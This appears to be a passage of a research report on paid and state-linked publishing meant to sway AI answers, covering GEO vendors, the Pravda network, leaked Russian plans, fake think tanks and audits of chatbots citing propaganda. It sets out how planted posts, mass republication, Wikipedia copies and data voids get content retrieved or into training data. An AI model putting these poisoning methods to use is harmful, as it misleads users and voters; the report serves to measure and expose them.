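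These promises go well beyond anything researchers have measured. Even the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which had no competing sources, reached only about 39% of answers in its first week, and DeepSeek cited nothing that week or in the repeat with ten more subjects. A listed company does have one advantage, because its own announcements are a natural source for questions about its earnings. An assistant might repeat the company's version without a vendor's help, and the vendor could still claim credit.

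CCTV tested the method in March 2026 with the help of an industry insider, who used a program called Liqing GEO to produce more than a dozen articles about the Apollo-9, a nonexistent wristband with "quantum entanglement sensing". According to China Daily, two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours when asked about such devices. If that report is right, the articles got a fake product recommended ahead of real ones in answer to a general shopping question, which is a stronger result than the Fudan team got with its keyboard. But this was a demonstration for a consumer-rights programme, and CCTV published no figures on how often the models failed to mention the wristband.

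### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also bought a campaign. They posed as scientists who wanted attention for a new publication and asked a vendor to promote PedoSAT, an imaging method they had made up. They chose the cheapest option, at $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the planted markers.

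The vendor used older accounts, which an ordinary publisher lacks. Their earlier posts dealt with unrelated commercial subjects. Four of the vendor's posts appeared on Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform that requires an account to have at least 1,000 followers before it can publish. The barriers that the researchers had measured with new accounts may therefore be lower for someone willing to pay.

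This test involved one purchase from one vendor, confirmed on one AI service, for a name that existed nowhere else. It shows that a customer can pay for posts and see them in an AI answer the same evening. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, and promoting a real product against established rivals would be much harder.

### Measurements of the market

The best evidence on real clients comes from a Chinese paid-content network that Tang and colleagues traced. They estimate that the network accounted for between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages that nine AI services cited, depending on how strictly they define a connection to it. On eight of the services, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the leading brands in the same categories.

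Those figures suggest that paid posts make up a noticeable part of what AI services read, at least for the questions the researchers asked. They are less informative about what clients gained by paying for the posts. A company that can afford promotion may already be well known, and the 52% does not show how often the services would have named the company without the posts. A researcher could test this by delaying the campaigns of a randomly chosen half of a vendor's new clients and comparing the two groups.

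Clients pay to gain customers, and the evidence is thinnest on whether optimization brings them any. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* concludes that content can influence an answer once a service has retrieved it. But it found no technique that consistently affects, across services and over time, whether services find a page or whether people click or buy.

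## State-linked publishing aimed at AI systems

Governments also pay for web content that AI systems may learn from or retrieve. Some hire marketing firms, as companies do. The Israeli government, for example, funds a think tank's website through an American advertising firm that sells influence over chatbot answers. Russian operations are better documented and mostly covert.

Crawlers collect almost any public page, so the presence of state propaganda in an AI system's data doesn't show that anyone published it to get it there. Researchers have to infer the purpose from leaked plans, public remarks and how the sites work. A leaked plan that names AI platforms as a target is much stronger evidence than a website that people find hard to use, which may simply be badly made.

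### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian material. VIGINUM, the French government service that investigates foreign influence online, exposed it in February 2024. It then had five sites aimed at Europe, which had posted over 150,000 articles in less than three months. By early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

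The network publishes no original reporting. It copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from state media such as RT and TASS, translates them automatically and posts them on many sites at once. The site aimed at Taiwan, for instance, called the BRICS group "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. The European Union has sanctioned some of the original outlets, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network still republishes their material.

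Estimates of the network's size vary. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* cites a figure of 150 sites from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counts 97 sites, which use 182 domains and subdomains. Much of the difference probably comes from about 40 Russian-language sites named after regions of Ukraine. NewsGuard includes these, while the American Sunlight Project treats similar sites as a separate branch.

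Axios also reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure is actually a yearly rate that the American Sunlight Project estimated from a small sample in early 2025. Its researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours and found an average of 213 per site. For 97 sites, this gives

213 × 97 × 182.5 ≈ 3.8 million articles a year

which is close to the project's own figure of "more than 3.6 million". The estimate is rough, because a single Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably too low, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

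The network's sites have very few readers. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. At the rate measured in January, the site would publish more than 50 articles for every visit. The American Sunlight Project also found 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's home pages, with a median of eight subscribers.

### Why AI systems might be the audience

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network's most likely audience was software, and introduced the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication meant to make language models repeat a political actor's claims. It first pointed to the sites' lack of readers. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap the text and scrolling sometimes fails, yet the operators seem to make no effort to fix these problems or attract an audience. By contrast, Russian propagandists spend money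 to attract readers elsewhere, and RT's website has clear menus and a working search box. The Pravda sites are also optimised for search engines, and each article appears at many addresses where a crawler might find it.

The project considered two other explanations, which could be true at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that journalists and Wikipedia editors come across their material. They may also be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it repeatedly in different places. More simply, the operators may report to a client who counts articles, which would give them little reason to care who reads them.

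The network's age is weak evidence for grooming. The American Sunlight Project argues that the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT was released. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, and a footnote in the project's own report gives early 2022. If either earlier date is right, the operators can't have started the network in response to ChatGPT, though they may have expanded it for that reason.

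The most quoted evidence of intent is a remark by John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer who lives in Moscow. At a conference there in January 2025, he told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Decoder quotes him as adding that more diverse information influences training more.

In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers, and Bernhard (2026) examined it for the German newsroom Correctiv in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*. The files connect Dougan to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which US and European authorities link to Russian military intelligence. They also include a reconstruction of a program he developed to spread false articles in bulk with the help of AI. Dougan worked on Storm-1516, a different operation from the Pravda network. His remark therefore shows that people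 in Russian influence work had the idea of changing AI systems, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

### Links from ordinary websites

Few people visit the Pravda sites directly, but many other websites link to them. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, is a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. Its analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites:

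| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, but not as part of an influence operation | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned influence operation | 3% |
| Link in a comment section or other minor part of the page | 5% |

Most of these sites published opinion or commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to Pravda articles as if they were reliable. About 40% of the pages had Russia or Ukraine in the headline. A writer who needs a source for a Russian official's statement may find the network's translation before the original, because the network publishes so much on these subjects.

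Search engines treat links as a sign that a page is relevant and trustworthy, so links to a Pravda article can raise its position in search results. An assistant that uses the search engine is then more likely to retrieve the article. This can happen even when the linking page says the article is false, much as the BBC's correction may have strengthened the invented hot-dog ranking. ISD counted links rather than changes in search rank, so the size of this effect is unknown. Audits have also found different rates at which chatbots repeat the network's claims.

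Wikipedia could carry material from the Pravda network into AI systems, because developers train on its text and assistants often retrieve its pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. When a Wikipedia editor repeats a claim from a Pravda article, the claim can reach a model even if the developer has blocked every Pravda site.

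### State propaganda in training archives

The network's pages have also entered Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive contained 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers find its pages by providing a sitemap, which lists them all. Ordinary sites do the same to appear in search engines, so the sitemap is only weak evidence that the site was aiming at AI training.

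DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, which is possible but far from certain. One monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, and 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of that. Filters and duplicate removal would reduce the number. If filters passed 7.2% of the articles, the rate Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comment sections, fewer than 3,000 would remain. That might still be a large share of the text on an obscure claim, but it would be a tiny share of the text on the war in Ukraine. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment tested a trigger phrase, not political claims.

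To find out whether state propaganda had reached a model's weights, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether the model continued them word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers tested material from other operations:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
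|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese PR firms | Pages without article text | No |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Yes | Almost word for word |

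DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model. That is probably true, but this test can't establish it, because models rarely memorise a text they have seen only once or twice. A model could learn a claim from thousands of different articles without being able to recite any of them.

Glassbridge's articles failed because their pages load the text with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. The network's paid press releases are ordinary web pages, and the crawler archived them properly. However, the CGTN release also appeared on the distribution service PR Newswire, and the model may have learned it from there instead.

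The Glassbridge design suggests that its operators weren't thinking about AI training, since they would otherwise have made the text readable to crawlers. OpenAI has described two other campaigns from China, which used ChatGPT to write comments and create images about US data centres and tariffs for people on social media. The best-documented Chinese cases are therefore weak evidence of an effort to influence AI systems. So are the two texts that Llama reproduced, which RT and CGTN published openly for human readers.

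### The Social Design Agency files

The strongest evidence that a Russian operation planned to influence AI systems comes from leaked files linked to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow PR firm. The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the firm for its work on Kremlin disinformation. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026 for Bloomberg. The plans for "Project 2026" include encyclopedia-style websites and fake think tanks.

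Two groups of journalists have compared parts of the files with what exists online. The table combines Bloomberg's findings with those in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026).

| Project | Planned or claimed in the files | Found by journalists online |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia for Armenia | A copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician, and 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, suspended by their host on 9 June |
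| "Knowledge base" for Germany | More than 200,000 pages already in a database, 100 articles edited each month for search engines, and six AI platforms "trained" each month | No site named |
| Think tank | A website in English, with German, French and Spanish versions to follow | The World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March 2026 |

The German plan is the clearest statement of intent, because it names AI platforms as a target and sets a monthly quota. It's unclear what "train" means. The agency can't train a commercial model itself, so it may have meant publishing pages for crawlers or feeding articles to chatbots in conversation. The figure of 200,000 pages comes from the project's own planners. Pages in a database may never have been published, and a contractor has a reason to make a project look advanced. The news site T-Online, quoted in osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert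 Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, describes the project as a Russia-friendly clone of Wikipedia.

The Armenian sites show that somebody carried out at least part of a similar plan. One site carried a copy of the Russian-language Wikipedia article on the Armenian diaspora, with references to the end of the Soviet Union removed. The link to the agency is circumstantial but plausible. The plan called for hosting in Turkey, and the company that hosted this site had an office there. Websites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure presents as the agency's partner, credited pictures to the site. But the three sites date from January and the proposal from April, so the proposal may describe work that had already begun.

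The think tank site has published articles that change the conclusions of real research. One summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion that is not in the paper, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani they believed the files were genuine. Bloomberg also used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots existed, almost all of them at one Russian address. Laine and colleagues caution that many files name no author, so a given plan may have come from the agency, the Russian presidential administration or someone else. Neither the agency nor the Kremlin answered the journalists' questions.

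### Institutes and journalists that lend authority

Other operations use experts' names to appear credible. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Russia, that had been promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 checked articles linked to the institute's experts were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found at least three of its current or former experts on the institute's list, none of whom had heard of the institute.

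The site publishes the copied research alongside the institute's own "sovereignty index", which favours Russia, and its polemical reports on Western countries. Readers who see respectable scholarship there may be more inclined to trust the index. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached fairly few people, and did not say that it was aimed at AI systems. The accounts used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts, not the articles on the site.

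The institute rejects the accusations. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and credits the sources of the other works in its library. OpenAI acknowledges that a few real people in Israel may represent the institute and that it can't determine how they are connected to the Russian accounts.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. These employees, acting in good faith, wrote much of the published research.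 The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, partly with fake leaked documents.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). As with the Burke Institute, the known facts fit an attempt to influence people at least as well as one to influence chatbots. A search-connected assistant could still retrieve the articles and present their claims as ordinary reporting.

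The evidence of intent is much stronger for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the Israeli government funds through Piro, an American advertising firm. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that the institute published over 100 articles in less than a month. Their headlines are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" An AI detection program rated three of the articles as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. The institute's site also has an llms.txt file, which is meant to help language models read a website.

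Many ordinary sites have such a file, so it proves little by itself. Piro's advertising is stronger evidence. The firm sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg wrote of AI models, "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's." Piro did not respond to Gault's request for comment.

Unlike the covert Russian sites, Hanover names Piro in a disclosure at the bottom of every page, and the firm files its reports with the US Department of Justice. The institute says it leaves out authors' names so that readers will judge the sources instead, and because the subject attracts harassment. However, a chatbot's user may not see the disclosure, because software that prepares training data often removes page footers, and an assistant can quote an article without mentioning who paid for it.

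### Volume, imitation and false expertise

The three methods help with different stages of the training and retrieval routes:

| Method | Example | Stage it mainly tries to pass | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Pravda network | Crawling and indexing | Duplicate removal and blocked domains |
| Imitation of reference works | Wikipedia copies for Armenia | Quality filters, and retrieval for factual questions | Competition from the original |
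| False expertise | Burke Institute, Hanover Institute | Selection as a source and use in the answer | The page has to be retrieved first |

Volume helps because each copy is another chance of being collected. If every copy had an independent chance *q* of entering a dataset, the chance that at least one of *n* copies got in would be

1 − (1 − q)^n

With *q* at 1% and 300 copies, this is about 95%, but the copies' chances aren't independent. Software that removes duplicates may keep only one copy in each language, and the Pravda network's operators have moved most of its sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a developer can exclude them with one rule. Liu and colleagues also found that volume seems to help less with retrieval than the choice of site. The network's best opportunities are probably data voids and languages with little other text.

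The operators of an imitation encyclopedia start with well-written text, which is likely to pass a quality filter, and need to change only a few sentences. But software may discard a lightly edited copy as a duplicate, and a search engine is unlikely to rank it above Wikipedia. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to stay up to date. That matters less when the goal is to get text into training data, because the site has to stay online only until a crawler saves it.

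Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that smaller languages are at greater risk, because developers may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sources. The three Armenian sites are a weak example of this, since the copied pages were in Russian, which has a large Wikipedia.

False expertise matters once an assistant has found a page and must decide whether to rely on it. An institute's name, a list of experts and a bibliography may make a claim look better supported. But Hanover writes about some of the most heavily covered subjects in the news, so a site only a few weeks old has to compete with newspapers, courts and UN agencies to be retrieved at all. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, new sites did worse than established ones even on invented subjects.

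Influence operations can avoid this problem by using invented journalists to place articles in news outlets that already appear in search results. These articles are also harder to exclude, because a developer who blocks the outlet loses its honest reporting too.

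## How often chatbots repeat state-linked claims

Audits have found chatbots repeating or citing Russian propaganda in anywhere from 5% to about 70% of their answers. The audits contradict each other less than this range suggests, because they used different questions, languages and scoring rules. Some counted any answer that mentioned a false claim, even to cast doubt on it, while others counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

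### Six audits

In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They criticised NewsGuard for keeping its full questions and coding rules private, using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

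In October 2025, ISD reported that four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in almost a fifth of their answers about the war in Ukraine. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of chatbots using 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation. Euronews covered the test in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, reported the highest figures in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The researchers deliberately asked about subjects that mainstream news outlets hardly cover.

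*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is by far the largest audit, covering 18,263 answers about the Latvian parliamentary election. It comes from the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom COE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga.

| Audit | Questions | Languages | Assistants | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Known examples in English | Ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
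| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, ten of them on obscure claims | English | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | Confirming the claim / linking to a Pravda site | 5% / 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | Almost 20% |
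| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from ten articles by one organisation | – | Several, including Gemini | Drawing on that material | About one in six of 3,000 |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims on Kremlin-aligned sites with little or no mainstream coverage | Known examples in English | Claude Sonnet 5 / Mistral Large | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% / 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | Russian / English / Latvian | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% / 9.8% / 4.0% |

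### Choosing the questions

The answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected show how much the questions matter. The team ran four copies of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, so every question received 32 answers. Their counts give these rates:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0% |
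| NewsGuard's questions | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 8.8% |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 12.5% |

GDI built every question around a data void, so its 70% figure describes the subjects on which an assistant is most likely to fail and is a poor guide to questions in general. A researcher who asked only about widely debunked claims would have concluded that chatbots never cite the network.

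Citations of state sources also varied by topic in ISD's audit. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, the chatbots cited these sources most often when asked about conscription and NATO (28.5%), and in at most 10% of answers about war crimes or refugees. Questions biased in Russia's favour also produced more of these citations than neutral ones.

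All these samples contain fewer independent observations than answers. One question makes up 7.7% of the sample used by Alyukov and colleagues, so a single claim repeated by every chatbot would have more than doubled their 5% figure. GDI asked Mistral one of its questions eight times. If it asked every model each question eight times, its 128 answers per model come from 16 questions.

### Counting the answers

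That question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had, but GDI says it had not. In one answer, Mistral said yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim, although Claude's answer gave readers good reason to doubt the claim.

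GDI also reports how often the models presented a repeated claim as true, which makes a stricter rate possible:

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

Even on subjects chosen to be difficult, the models presented the claim as fact in a fifth to a third of answers. The same model could also answer one question very differently each time. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

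Chatbots that often cite state-linked sources may not often repeat their claims, and vice versa. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot gave nearly all of the 34 answers with Pravda links, but only four of the 34 used a link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, more than any other chatbot. Yet it cited Russian state sources less than the other chatbots in ISD's audit, so a ranking by citations alone would make it look safe. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a small Latvian test with four questions, also found Gemini the "cleanest" of five chatbots.

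Counting links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sites Claude had used.

### The Latvian election

Latvians elected a new parliament on 3 October 2026. Russian is widely spoken in the country, and the European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) calls Latvia's experience a battle against Russian digital warfare. This makes the election a good place to check whether covert publishers are influencing AI systems.

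StratCom COE found that Russian-language answers were almost nine times as likely as Latvian ones to cite a source that a hostile state owns or influences. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most of the others were to Russian state media and institutions that publish under their own names.

The network's share of answers must have been tiny. Suppose that a Russian-language answer with any hostile sources had three of them on average, and that 1% of these were Pravda sites. Then 100 Russian-language answers would contain about one Pravda citation:

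100 × 0.346 × 3 × 0.01 ≈ 1

The answers were generally factual, so 34.6% is not a rate of false claims. An assistant may reasonably cite the Russian foreign ministry for what the ministry said. However, the assistants rarely told readers that a source was affiliated with a state, and voters need to know about that affiliation to allow for the source's bias.

### Why source selection fits the evidence better

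Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how assistants find and choose sources, not to coordinated interference. When someone asks a question in Russian, the assistant probably searches in Russian, and many of the established, free-to-read news sites in that language belong to the Russian state.

Other results from the audit support this explanation. Citations of hostile sources did not increase as the vote approached, although a campaign aimed at the election would probably have intensified. The sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had alternatives. In the comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, even though Russian speakers are a much smaller part of the Swedish electorate and a propagandist would have had less reason to target them. The centre suggests that Latvia's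 Russian-language media, which reflect years of Russian influence, pushed the Latvian figure higher.

State media are a small part of the Russian-language web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supply 1.0% of the Russian pages in FineWeb-2, a public multilingual training collection. Even a small share could explain the 34.6%, because an answer can cite many pages. If each citation has a 4.2% chance of leading to a state source, and the chances are independent, about 35% of answers with ten citations will include at least one. State media's share is probably higher than 1.0% among Russian pages about politics, since that figure covers all pages, including shops and recipes.

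Ordinary search engines also return a lot of this material. *SWARM* (2026) collected search results for 20 recurring Russian narratives in nine languages, using both neutral and propagandistic wording. Of the 2,183 pages in the released dataset, 15% came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. An assistant that relies on such results would draw on the same material even if nobody had tried to influence the assistant.

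ISD's results are compatible with those from Latvia. The analysis site Riddle reports that the language of the question made little difference in ISD's audit, but that audit covered five western European languages and left out Russian. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* describes a test that included Russian and measured claims instead of citations. The Chinese model DeepSeek's answers were all accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin terminology. For Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, 86% of Russian answers endorsed Kremlin propaganda, and 86% of the same questions in English were met with a refusal to answer.

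The sources a model is given can change its answers. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles and asked them which country disputed territories belong to, using 720 questions about 251 territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media was supplied, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. The articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations of model and setup, and increased it in two. Supplying articles from all the rival countries made a model's answers more consistent across languages, but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The four models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old.

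### What the Latvian audit can't rule out

The lack of an increase before the vote is weak evidence that the Pravda network had no effect. The network posts at a steady rate whether or not an election is near, so its effect could have been the same throughout the audit.

The 1% figure covers only sites that the researchers could identify as part of the network. A claim that moved from a Pravda article into Wikipedia or a newspaper would count as coming from an ordinary source. An article from a fake think tank that nobody had yet exposed would also count as an ordinary source.

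Openly published material may still be intended to influence chatbots' answers. Russian state media exist partly to persuade people abroad, and they can write for AI search as easily as marketers can. Euronews raises the possibility that states are already using GEO. The material gets into answers when chatbots select it as a source, and Russia's long investment in Russian-language media helps explain why so much of it is available.

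An average over thousands of answers could also hide a brief failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video linked to Russia that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. Breaking news creates a data void that may close within days, so researchers have to test before it closes to observe the effect.

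### State media in training data

Citation counts don't measure what a model learned in training. The best evidence on that comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature*. Five of them follow Chinese state media from training data to chatbots' answers.

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long stretches of wording from these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched.

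Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, since other sites had copied the wording. Multiplying the two figures gives

1.64% × 12% ≈ 0.2%

Li and colleagues counted only pages from state media's own sites, which also made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their data. The two teams used different datasets and definitions, so the exact agreement is partly luck. Still, a count of known sites may miss most of the state's text, and audits that count citations could too.

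Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

To test whether such material changes a model's answers, the team further trained three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original data. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and the third on random Chinese web text. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if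 the training had no effect. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

After training on 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by describing China as a democratic country. The model trained on random web text answered that China was an autocracy, as the original model had. Training on Chinese text also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

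This is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, but 6,400 articles probably have more effect on a model that has read little Chinese than on a commercial one. For commercial models, the team had to rely on comparisons between languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but did no better than chance on questions about other subjects. The same pattern appeared when another language model judged answers to questions from real users. This judge also rated larger models as more favourable in Chinese than smaller ones from the same company (88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet).

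The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. Russia was not among them. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language.

Differences between languages may have other causes. People writing in Chinese may be more positive about China even without state involvement, and censorship removes critical text from the web, so models can't learn from it. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. They also think the influence has so far been unintentional, because these governments were writing for their own citizens. Their results support the idea that large amounts of state text can shape a model's weights, but are not evidence that anyone has groomed a model on purpose.

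### An estimate for the Pravda network

The Pravda network produces far less text than a country's entire state media. An upper estimate of its share starts from the roughly 3.6 million articles a year that the American Sunlight Project calculated. Suppose that every article has 500 tokens and that all of them enter a training set the size of FineWeb, the English collection that Li and colleagues examined, which has over 15 trillion tokens:

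3,600,000 × 500 = 1.8 billion tokens

1.8 billion / 15 trillion = 0.00012 = 0.012%

This is before filtering, and many of the articles aren't in English, so the actual share is likely to be much smaller. The lower estimates use the roughly 40,000 articles DFRLab found in Common Crawl and the 7.2% filter rate applied to them earlier.

| Assumption | Articles | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
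|---|---|---|---|
| A full year's articles, all included | 3.6 million | 1.8 billion | 0.012% |
| Only the archived articles from the English site | 40,000 | 20 million | 0.00013% |
| Only 7.2% of the archived articles pass the filters | 2,880 | 1.4 million | 0.00001% |

The size of the training set also matters. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), most training sets contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, and a small one would hold only a sample of the web.

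Even 0.012% may be harmful, since researchers have measured effects from vaccine misinformation at a share of 0.001%. But that misinformation covered a single subject, while the Pravda network republishes whatever pro-Russian channels post, on thousands of subjects.

Openly published state media are a much larger source here too. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb after filtering, nearly 3,000 times the 2,880 in the table. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because their count covers 12 years of crawls and counts a page again each time a later crawl saved it. Even so, such training data probably contains far more text from outlets such as RT than from the Pravda network.

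The Pravda network could matter more in small languages. Its average site publishes about 39,000 articles a year, or 19 million tokens at 500 tokens each. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model covering 34 European languages, for which the team had 9.8 billion unique tokens of Latvian. A Latvian Pravda site with average output would add 0.2% to that in one year, about 17 times the highest share in the table. This is hypothetical, because the team blocked known propaganda sites and the network's sites vary greatly in output. State media already supply much larger shares of the text in some small languages, including 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined.

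### Grooming or data voids?

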